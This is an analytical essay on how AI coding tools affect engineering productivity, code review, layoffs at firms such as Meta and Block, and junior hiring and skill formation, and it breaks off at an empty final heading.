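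Review had already become the constraint at Anthropic when Claude's share was about 80%, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relates. Anthropic called it an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If writing takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

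times as fast. Suppose writing took 40% of an engineer's time and is now 45 times as fast. The engineer then gets through work 1.6 times as fast, and even instant writing would only raise that to 1.7. The rest of the 45-fold rise would have to come from work that engineers used to skip, from longer code, or from agents that work without much supervision.

Claude's role in deciding what to do is smaller than its share of the code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. Claude probably also writes much of the code for the work it doesn't lead.

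None of these figures measures concentration among Anthropic's engineers. A 45-fold average increase could mean that everyone contributes about 45 times as much, or that a tenth of the engineers contribute over 400 times as much and the rest hardly more than before. Anthropic is also unusual because it has early access to its own models, its engineers know them well, and it benefits when investors believe that AI can write software. Other firms may see similar changes later, but Chen and Stratton's average increase of 30% is a better guide to what most of them had seen by early 2026.

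### When AI reviews the code as well

Code review will stop being scarce if AI can do it, and firms are already trying AI review tools. In mid-2025, three quarters of the 400 companies in Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* had tried at most one such tool in the previous three months. Use has since grown quickly. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

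Atlassian, which makes Jira, has its own AI tool review every pull request first, and a human reviewer makes the final decision on the tool's suggestions. Atlassian says the time from opening a pull request to completing it has fallen by 45%, or more than a day, since it built and adopted the tool in early 2025. But Atlassian sells the tool, gives no comparison with teams that didn't use it, and measures speed rather than faults caught. Much of the saving could come from developers getting comments within minutes instead of waiting for a colleague to be free.

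On many public projects, human review of agents' work is already rare. The technology blog Votazz (2026) reports that 61% of AI agents' pull requests received no review before someone merged or closed them. Of those that were reviewed, only about 10% were reviewed by people alone. The figures may overstate how often firms skip review, because a public project with one active contributor has nobody else to ask. But they suggest that when reviewers are scarce, review may not happen at all, so users find the faults and no group of experts gains influence.

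*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. The paper relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI must fix real problems in open-source projects. The best systems went from solving under 2% of the problems to more than 70% in about two years. This is strong evidence that agents can write correct fixes, but weaker evidence that they can replace human review, because SWE-bench checks each fix by running tests, and someone has already decided what those tests should require.

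A good reviewer also catches problems that nobody specified, such as the gate codes in the courier notes. Atlassian's tool compares a change with the requirements in the linked Jira issue, according to Votazz. If the issue doesn't mention privacy, the change meets every requirement. A capable AI reviewer may raise the problem anyway, and could do so more reliably than a tired colleague. But if the same model wrote the code, it may miss the same problems when reviewing it.

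Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers who studied commits and releases expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. In the production function, output rises by 131% if AI triples the code and doubles the review, compared with 24% if it only triples the code. If AI review proves reliable, Chen and Stratton's finding that firms ship little extra software could therefore soon be out of date, and the third premise would become much more plausible.

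A third input would then hold the work back. Someone must decide what to build, set the standards that the AI reviewer applies and answer for failures. If this direction, D, is as important as code and review, the formula becomes

Y = (⅓C⁻³ + ⅓R⁻³ + ⅓D⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review were unlimited but direction stayed the same, output would rise by 44%. The value would move again, this time to the people who provide direction. Some would be expert engineers, but others would be product managers or staff who know the customers well, so an elite of engineers would not necessarily end up in control.

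Reliable AI review would also reduce the number of expert reviewers a firm needs. In Garicano's model, if each inspection takes a tenth of a day, a firm with 1,000 engineers needs 100 experts to inspect every task. If an AI reviewer can safely approve 80% of the tasks and pass the rest to experts, the firm needs only 20. This would concentrate expert judgement in fewer people, but the firm would no longer need the other 80 experts.

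## Cost pressure and team size

If AI could safely approve most code, a firm would have more expert reviewers than it needed. It could dismiss some of them or assign them to build something new, depending partly on its finances. The fourth premise is that firms under cost pressure keep a few strong engineers and shed the others or never hire them. Chen and Stratton found no measurable effect on employment across 718 firms, so the most direct evidence comes from individual companies that have tried to work with far fewer people.

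A firm under cost pressure may want a smaller payroll because its sales are weak or its investors want more profit, or it may be content with its payroll but need money for AI. Either situation can favour giving the work to a few engineers.

### Ten engineers on a smaller budget

Suppose the ten engineers in the invented team cost $200,000 each, or $2 million a year. The firm cuts the team's budget to $1.5 million, which must also cover $50,000 of AI use per engineer. Each engineer now costs $250,000, so the firm can keep six.

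The team's ten members produce 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20 units a week, or 50 in total. The lowest four produce only 6 of those units, so if they leave, the other six need to produce 1.14 times as much as before (50/44) to make up for them. If all ten produced the same amount, the six would need to produce 1.67 times as much (10/6).

The next table shows the multiple needed under other budgets, and for a team with smaller differences (3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7). In that team, the best quarter produces about twice as much as the weakest quarter, which is close to the usual result in Prechelt's collection of timed experiments.

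| The firm's decision | Engineers kept | Ten equal engineers | Milder differences | Invented team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $2 million as before, including AI | 8 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Spend $1.5 million, without AI | 7 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Spend $1.5 million, including AI | 6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Cut the team by 60% | 4 | 2.50 | 1.92 | 1.32 |

Most of the incentive to shrink the invented team comes from differences among its engineers that existed before AI. Even without AI, the firm could dismiss three people and lose only 8% of its output. The incentive also depends on pay varying less than output. If the firm paid its engineers in proportion to their output, dismissing the weakest would save very little.

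The cost of AI favours strong engineers in another way. The team's work costs $40,000 a year for each unit finished per week, so $50,000 of AI has to add 1.25 units a week to be equally good value. If AI raises everyone's finished work by 20%, it adds 4 units to the best engineer's output and 0.2 to the weakest's. Only the top two engineers would gain enough to justify the expense, so a firm short of money might buy AI only for them. But if the tool tripled the weakest engineer's output, it would be worth buying for that engineer too.

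### An engineer whose work shows up elsewhere

These calculations are correct only if measured output matches true output. Suppose one of the two engineers credited with 2 units spends most of the week reviewing the best engineer's code, teaching colleagues and dealing with failures. The firm dismisses this engineer along with the other three. The best engineer has to take over some of that work, and their output drops from 20 units to 15. The six who remain produce 39 units, so they must produce 1.28 times as much instead of 1.14 times.

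Keeping the reviewer and dismissing one of the engineers who produce 3 units would have raised the multiple only slightly, to 1.16. A firm that isn't sure what a low-output engineer does should therefore find out before making cuts. If the four who left had been responsible for 14 of the 44 units credited to the others, the multiple would have been 1.67, and the firm would have gained nothing by choosing the lowest producers.

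A low rating can also reflect the task. When Meta dismissed "low performers" in 2025, an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that searching for new ideas can look like low performance in the short run.

### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Meta's leaders planned something close to what the premise describes. Katie Paul of Reuters describes the plan in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), drawing on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Under Project OT (Organization Transformation), AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small "talent-dense" groups would oversee them. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% in two waves, in May and November. They would also close open positions and push out people they considered poor performers. A human-resources executive expected the reduction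 to be at least as large as Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

A pilot the year before had used five "pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, according to TechSpot. They built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of six-month plans. Meta then circulated an "AI-Native Playbook", in which pods of three to five people replaced product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. The company also built a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical "10X Performer" employees, and planned to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers.

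Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 others into AI roles that week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round. By the end of May, transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30%.

Meta's internal figures, which compare 2026 with the year before, suggest why the plan was in trouble.

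| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

If the first two figures are comparable, pass-through was about 16%. They may not be, because a change to an internal platform doesn't always lead to a new feature for users. The figures also lack a control group, but they are consistent with Demirer and colleagues' finding that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it.

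A 36% rise in features would be just enough to cut the invented team by 60%, since its best four engineers would have to produce 1.32 times as much as before. It would fall far short in the team with milder differences, where the best four would have to produce 1.92 times as much. Time spent on incidents raises both requirements. If ten engineers each spent a tenth of their time on incidents before AI, and the total time spent on incidents then rose by 70%, four engineers handling all of it would lose over 40% of their time. In the invented team, those four would have to produce about 2.1 times as much per hour of development as they did before AI. Meta's 36% rise implies about 1.5 times as much per hour, after allowing for the extra time its staff already spent on incidents.

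Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work, such as producing training data for AI. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company told Reuters that the 60% figure applied only to the most drastic scenarios for certain teams, that it had excluded several major units, and that redeploying people was always an option. It said it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company or assumed it would carry out every scenario. It declined to comment on the internal data.

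Reuters could not find out why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then, employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning the spending on AI. In July he told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as he expected over the previous four months, though he still expected benefits within three to six months. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* notes that Meta still uses small AI-assisted teams and may still pursue the broader plan. Zuckerberg ruled out only further company-wide layoffs in 2026.

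Project OT shows that a large firm will seriously consider keeping only a small elite, but Meta was less selective in practice. Gergely spoke to teams that lost critical knowledge of their software when Meta moved their key engineers to AI training work. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems singled out people on medical leave for the layoffs. Meta says that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions. But if a firm did rank staff by recent activity, even an excellent engineer would come near the bottom while on leave.

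### Block and the charge of "AI washing"

Block, the payments company behind Cash App and Square, cut a much larger share of its staff. In February 2026 it announced that it would shrink from 10,000 employees to just over 6,000. Banking Dive reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's tools could "do more and do it better".

Narayanan and Kapoor treat Block as an example of AI washing, noting that it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay. The offer suggests that Block wanted to pay more for selected people.

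Their other examples are Snap and Intuit. When Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, its chief executive mainly cited AI, but an activist investor had been demanding cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in various roles in its augmented reality division, whereas AI would probably affect programmers throughout the company. Journalists linked Intuit's 3,000 job cuts to AI until its chief executive denied any connection.

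Narayanan and Kapoor also cite broader evidence:

- In a survey by the website ResumeTemplates, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it goes down better than financial trouble.
- New York asks companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.
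- In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% because of AI they had already put to use.

The New York figures are weaker than they look, because a company has little reason to volunteer in a legal filing that it cut jobs because of AI. The last survey also doesn't fit the label "AI washing" very well. Executives who cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work may be wrong about AI, but they aren't inventing an excuse. Meta is an example, since it described its plan for agents to take over people's work in internal documents. Many firms may therefore be cutting staff because of AI before it has replaced anyone's work.

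Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, gives the best defence of the company's cuts in an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. She said that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block was aiming for $2 million in 2026. She also said that its developers had become 40% more productive since September, and that a risk model that used to take three months to build had taken a fraction of that time. By her account, managers planned the cuts from the bottom up, with no overall target.

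The 2026 target provides almost no evidence about AI. Going from 10,000 people to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee by a factor of 1.67, and Block's forecast of 18% growth in gross profit brings that to 1.97. Block would nearly double the figure even if the remaining employees worked as before, as long as gross profit grew as forecast.

Block kept six people in ten, as in the worked example. If all its workers were equally productive, those who stayed would each have to produce 67% more to maintain output. Ahuja's 40% gain would be just enough if productivity varied as it does in the example's team with milder differences, and if Block kept the most productive people. But that figure is for developers, and many of the 4,000 people Block cut were not developers.

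In the third quarter of 2026, Block's gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, and its product development spending was 11% lower, at $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Dorsey says Block also develops and ships products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). The cuts did no obvious damage to the business within eight months, which counts against the harshest critics.

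Profit is a poor measure of engineering output, however. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with new consumer loans up 40%. Growth in lending doesn't show that each engineer produced more software. Product development spending also fell much less than headcount. Either Block mainly cut staff in other departments, or it now spends more on each remaining developer, perhaps partly on AI.

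The savings also weren't immediate, because the restructuring cost about $495 million, or roughly $124,000 for each job cut. At that rate, the firm in the worked example would spend $495,000 to dismiss four engineers, almost all of the $500,000 it hoped to save in the first year.

Dorsey has since shifted the emphasis of his explanation. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that in December he blamed a chain of command that slowed down information, and described a model with fewer managers. Removing managers might make a company faster, but it doesn't concentrate software development among a few engineers.

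### Other reasons to cut

Block had good reasons to cut costs even without AI. Dorsey admits that the company hired too many people during the pandemic. Its workforce grew from about 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, and it ran separate organisations for Square and Cash App until mid-2024, according to The Decoder. Dorsey also said that over-hiring only partly explained the growth, because Block had expanded into lending and banking. Block keeps 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit, compared with 41 cents at PayPal and 53 at Adyen, according to CTech, and its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025.

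Gergely notes that Meta also laid off a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, then hired enough people to return to its 2022 size by 2025. A firm that does this may cut staff again for the same reasons.

Interest rates probably matter less for the job cuts of 2026 than for earlier ones. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made firms less willing to pay engineers for products that wouldn't earn money for years. That timing fits the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better.

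A change in US tax law also made engineers more expensive. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A firm that earned $2 million and spent it all on American engineers made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year. It owed $378,000 in tax, which is 21% of the remaining $1.8 million. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so this rule can't easily explain a decision to dismiss American engineers the following spring.

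Spending on data centres is a more likely cause of the layoffs at Meta, which plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. But even if each of the 8,000 people cost $500,000 a year, Meta would save only $4 billion, about 3% of that investment. The saving is closer to the cost of its employees' own AI use. Huang and colleagues estimate that cost at close to $50,000 per employee at list prices, which comes to nearly $4 billion across Meta's 75,000 people.

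Pay at Meta shows more clearly how AI spending can favour a few. Meta cut most employees' stock awards by 5%, after a 10% cut the year before, while offering some AI specialists bonuses of $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zuckerberg cuts Meta employee bonuses by 5%, follows 10% reduction last year*. It also planned bonuses of up to 300% of base pay for a small group of top performers, according to People Matters' *After 1,000 layoffs, Meta lines up 300% bonuses for top performers*. These awards make pay more concentrated, but they don't show how much of Meta's software the recipients write. The highest-paid specialists may work on AI models while other engineers maintain Instagram.

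### Who gets the tokens

Firms could direct AI towards their best engineers through token budgets, which limit how much AI each employee may use. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies, most of which had a hard cap, but the amounts varied enormously.

| Company | Monthly budget per employee |
|---|---|
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Uber | $1,500 |
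| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 |
| Cybersecurity company, juniors | $800 |
| Cybersecurity company, senior staff | $1,600–$4,000 |
| Travel technology company | usually $200, but up to tens of thousands |

Uber set its limit after spending its annual budget for two coding tools in four months, and it allows exceptions case by case. The cybersecurity company has softer limits, and anyone who exceeds them talks to a manager. Its data scientists get the most tokens because working with large data sets uses more of them. The travel company uses seniority and role to decide who gets more tokens. An American airline sets aside part of each project's expected revenue for tokens.

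None of these companies seems to set budgets by measured output. Senior staff get larger budgets, which will concentrate AI use somewhat, but a senior title isn't the same as expertise. SemiAnalysis, where Huang and colleagues work, sets no limits because it regards its heaviest users as its top performers. Employees there decide how much they need, and the heavy users may have been top performers before they used AI heavily.

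The caps also matter less than they appear to, since most employees at many of these firms never come close to theirs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs an average of $150–$250 per developer a month. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, that adds 1–1.5% to the cost of employment, compared with 25% in the worked example. Only a few very heavy spenders, such as Meta, therefore have a strong reason to employ fewer engineers to cover the cost of AI. Elsewhere, at Anthropic's averages, AI for all ten engineers would cost $18,000–$30,000 a year, less than a sixth of the cost of employing one of them.

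### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project stalled. A low truck factor is a reason for a firm not to concentrate its work among a few engineers, however good they are.

In 2016, Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated truck factors for 133 popular GitHub projects. They worked out who had written each file, then removed the most important authors one at a time until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough. Avelino and other colleagues later studied 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 had at some point lost all the developers they depended on. New developers took over 128 of those (41%), and the rest did not recover.

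These were open-source projects, where maintainers can leave without notice and nobody has to replace them. A firm can hire a successor or pay someone to stay, but it also usually has customers who expect the software to keep working.

Spreading knowledge of a system among a few more people quickly reduces the risk of losing everyone who understands it. Suppose each engineer has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If only one person understands the system, the chance of losing that knowledge is 10%. If three people do, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1%. Layoffs can make departures more likely, and Gergely argues that the best engineers leave first because they have the most offers. But even if each engineer's chance of leaving doubles to 20%, the chance of losing all three is only 0.8%.

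Very small teams also struggle to cover ordinary absences. Gergely reckons that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. In a team of three, each engineer would be on call every third week, and if one is on holiday and another is ill, the third has to do everything. Gergely adds that people on small teams get less feedback from colleagues and have little time to try out ideas.

AI could make a low truck factor less dangerous, since an agent can read a whole system and explain it to a newcomer in minutes. But it can explain what the code does more easily than why someone wanted it that way, unless the reasons are written down. A firm that intends to rely on a few people would benefit from having them record the reasons for their decisions before they leave.

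### Firms that already work with small teams

Small teams could run very large services before AI wrote code. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014, the messaging service had 32 engineers and about 450 million users, or about 14 million users per engineer. A tiny, successful company in 2026 therefore isn't proof of what AI can do. WhatsApp had kept its product simple, though, so its example doesn't show that a bank or a hospital could manage with 32 engineers.

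Elon Musk said that Twitter's staff fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months of his buying the company in 2022. The service survived, although many people had predicted its collapse. But in March 2023 a faulty configuration change stopped links and images from working, and the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had assigned only one reliability engineer to the project involved.

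Successful small companies are also easier to find than failed ones. If a hundred founders each tried to build a product alone with agents and three succeeded, we would probably hear about the three. Gergely believes startup engineering teams really are getting smaller, but points out that those companies grew slowly from a small base. Meta, by contrast, tried to shrink large teams within a year, when thousands of people already depended on one another's knowledge.

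He also describes a human-resources software startup that has a single engineer run each project and says the approach works well. This resembles the future Miessler predicts in that each project depends on one person, but the company's development work is spread across its 70 engineers.

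## Junior hiring and the supply of future experts

If a firm stops hiring beginners, its engineering staff becomes smaller, more senior, or both, even if it dismisses no one, because every year some engineers leave and some juniors are promoted. Over many years, this could leave software development to a small group of experts, because people who never get a first job can't become experts.

### Senior staff and top performers

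A workforce can become more senior without a few top performers doing most of the work. Suppose a firm has four juniors who each produce 2 units a week and six seniors who each produce 5. The firm stops hiring juniors, and as each of the four leaves, it either hires a senior as a replacement or leaves the job empty.

| | Start | Seniors replace the juniors | Nobody replaces the juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
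| Engineers | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Total output | 38 | 50 | 30 |
| Seniors' share of output | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Each senior's share of output | 13% | 10% | 17% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Equivalent number of equal engineers | 8.7 | 10 | 6 |

If a firm replaces all its juniors with seniors, seniors do all the work, but it is spread more evenly than before. If the firm doesn't replace them, each senior's share rises only because fewer people remain. A fall in junior hiring therefore supports the prediction that work will concentrate among a few expert engineers only if firms also employ fewer engineers overall or come to depend more on particular ones.

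### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on beginners. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

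Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and 16%, which aren't comparable because they adjusted for events at individual firms. There is no such gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

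Software developers are in the most exposed group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, reports large falls in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest group and growth for older developers. Its text gives no percentages, but Sivan quotes the first version of the study as finding a 20% fall for the youngest developers between October 2022 and July 2025.

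But coding tools can't explain most of the 19% gap, because the estimated decline for young workers is almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. The gap also involves few people, since workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample's employment in November 2022. If that age group made up the same share of engineers and all those young engineers disappeared, everyone else's average share of the work would rise by only 8%.

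Several findings make it harder to blame AI:

- Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by about 30. Nearly half of the fall only reversed the earlier boom.
- The decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrinks from 18 points to 9 after an adjustment for how many workers have degrees. Graduates may have had other troubles, or AI may replace the sort of knowledge that colleges teach.
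- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey.

The last discrepancy matters less for software because the two sources give similar figures, 23 and 21 points, for professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

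### Firms that recruited people to bring in AI

ADP's records don't show which firms use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) identifies firms that do by searching the job advertisements of 281,000 American firms for jobs that involve building generative AI into the firm's work. It finds 10,433 firms with at least one such advertisement and uses LinkedIn profiles to compare their staff with staff at the other firms.

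Junior employment followed the same path in both groups until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen by about 9% at the adopting firms relative to the others. As in the payroll study, the fall came mainly from slower hiring. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to do so.

This doesn't show that the adopters came to rely on an elite. Hosseini and Lichtinger count anyone at "Associate" level or above as senior, and these people made up 59% of the adopters' staff. They also found that employment fell most for juniors from mid-ranking universities, and less for those from the most and least prestigious. If firms had kept their remaining places for the most promising beginners, we might expect juniors from the least prestigious universities to have fared worst, although prestige is only a rough guide to ability.

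The timing is also odd, because the fall began in the first quarter of 2023, when firms had barely started using ChatGPT, and the data end in March 2025, before agents had spread widely. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut back because they expected AI to do junior work soon, and not hiring someone costs less than dismissing them later. They add that the decline may prove temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

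Experiments in which AI helps novices most seem to imply that firms should want more novices. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model shows why they might not. For a task that juniors still do, the amount of junior labour a firm needs changes by the factor

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the juniors' gain in productivity and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects a shift towards tasks that have become cheaper. If juniors become 50% more productive and σ is 0.5, the firm needs at least 18% less junior labour for the task, because it has little use for extra work of that kind. But the model assumes the firm produces no more than before. A firm that used AI to build more software could need just as many juniors.

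### Interest rates, remote work and other countries

Technology hiring weakened before AI could do much of the work. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018, and for nearly all of that period the best coding tools were autocomplete and chatbots. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared.

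Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later decline, because the gap in the payroll data kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. According to the dashboard, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 when the broadest set of controls is used, and the earlier ones were mostly due to causes other than AI. AI models were much better by 2024, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline.

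Remote work may also make beginners less worth hiring, because they learn less when their colleagues aren't nearby. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that differences in the data explain the disagreement.

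Results from other countries are mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not. The study could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian firms have been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused that decline.

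But totals for all occupations can hide what is happening in software. Statistics Canada found that employment among people under 30 in coding-intensive occupations was stagnant (cited in Business Data Lab, 2026). In Sweden, researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. ProMarket reports that the change in hiring was about four times as large as the change in departures. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, so special protection for beginners doesn't explain the lack of layoffs. A large Danish study, by contrast, found that AI had changed people's tasks but not their employment, hours or pay.

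SIEPR also reports that job advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year, and that firms in one American study employed 10% more people two years after adopting AI. Beginners could still be struggling if the new jobs are going to experienced people. The evidence for a shift towards senior engineers is fairly good in the United States, though AI's role is uncertain. None of these studies measures whether particular engineers do more of the work.

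### The training argument

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could matter a great deal if it lasted, because today's juniors are the source of tomorrow's experts. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers become experts by doing routine work, such as fixing small faults, while someone more experienced corrects them.
2. AI takes over the routine work.
3. Beginners then cost more to train than they produce, so each firm does better by hiring people whom other firms have trained.
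4. If most firms do this, fewer people become experts, and more of the important work depends on those who already are.

Little direct evidence supports the claim that routine work creates expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. This suggests that employers value experience, but not that the experience must come from routine tasks. In Nichols's course, more experienced programmers were no faster at small exercises. Experience may matter more for judging a design or knowing a firm's systems, and a junior might learn those things by sitting in on design discussions as well as by fixing bugs.

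Hosseini and Lichtinger provide some evidence that AI is taking the routine work. They compared the tasks listed in job advertisements before and after ChatGPT appeared. At adopting firms, tasks that AI could do became less common in advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors, although the result for juniors was only marginally significant. Senior tasks did not move into junior jobs to replace them. However, advertisements are an imperfect record of people's actual work, and Chen and Stratton found that coding tasks made up a slightly larger share of engineers' work after firms adopted Copilot or Cursor.

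AI could give firms a reason not to train beginners by making their routine work less valuable. Suppose a beginner costs a firm $130,000 a year, including the time seniors spend teaching, and does routine work worth the same amount, so the firm breaks even. If AI reduces the value of that work to $70,000, the firm loses $60,000 a year, or $120,000 over two years of training. It might recover the money over the next four years by paying the trained engineer $30,000 a year less than their work is worth. But a rival that spent nothing on training could offer the engineer that $30,000 as extra salary.

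Beginners could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s, but few could afford a cut of $60,000. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s that employers will also pay for training in general skills when workers can't easily earn the full value of those skills elsewhere. An engineer who knows one firm's payment system is worth more to that firm than to a rival, and changing jobs takes effort. Training would also cost firms less if AI made beginners more productive. A junior who uses agents to produce $130,000 of work again costs nothing to train, provided that seniors don't spend longer checking it.

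### What programmers learn with AI help

A firm could keep hiring juniors and still end up with few experts if AI prevents them from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI hinders learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without help from AI.

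The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding bugs, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code particularly need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn.

Participants who mostly let the assistant write the code tended to score below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it scored 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a gap of this size would grow or disappear over several years at work. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial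 reason to look for this result.

Complete beginners fared better in an earlier experiment. In 2023, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 children and teenagers, about half of whom could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. Those with Codex completed more of the exercises. They did no worse when they had to modify code by hand, and scored slightly higher a week later without AI, though that difference could have been due to chance. They had to work on the code themselves after Codex produced it, which may be why they learned as much as the others.

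An experiment in mathematics gives the clearest evidence that the tool's design affects learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam.

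AI can therefore teach, or at least do little harm to learning, when people have to think about what it produces. But firms have an incentive to let juniors skip that thinking, since a junior with a deadline finishes sooner by accepting the code. A firm that wanted future experts could ask juniors to explain each change or to work on some bugs without AI, but it would have to pay for the extra hours, and the juniors might leave once trained.

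### How long a shortage could last

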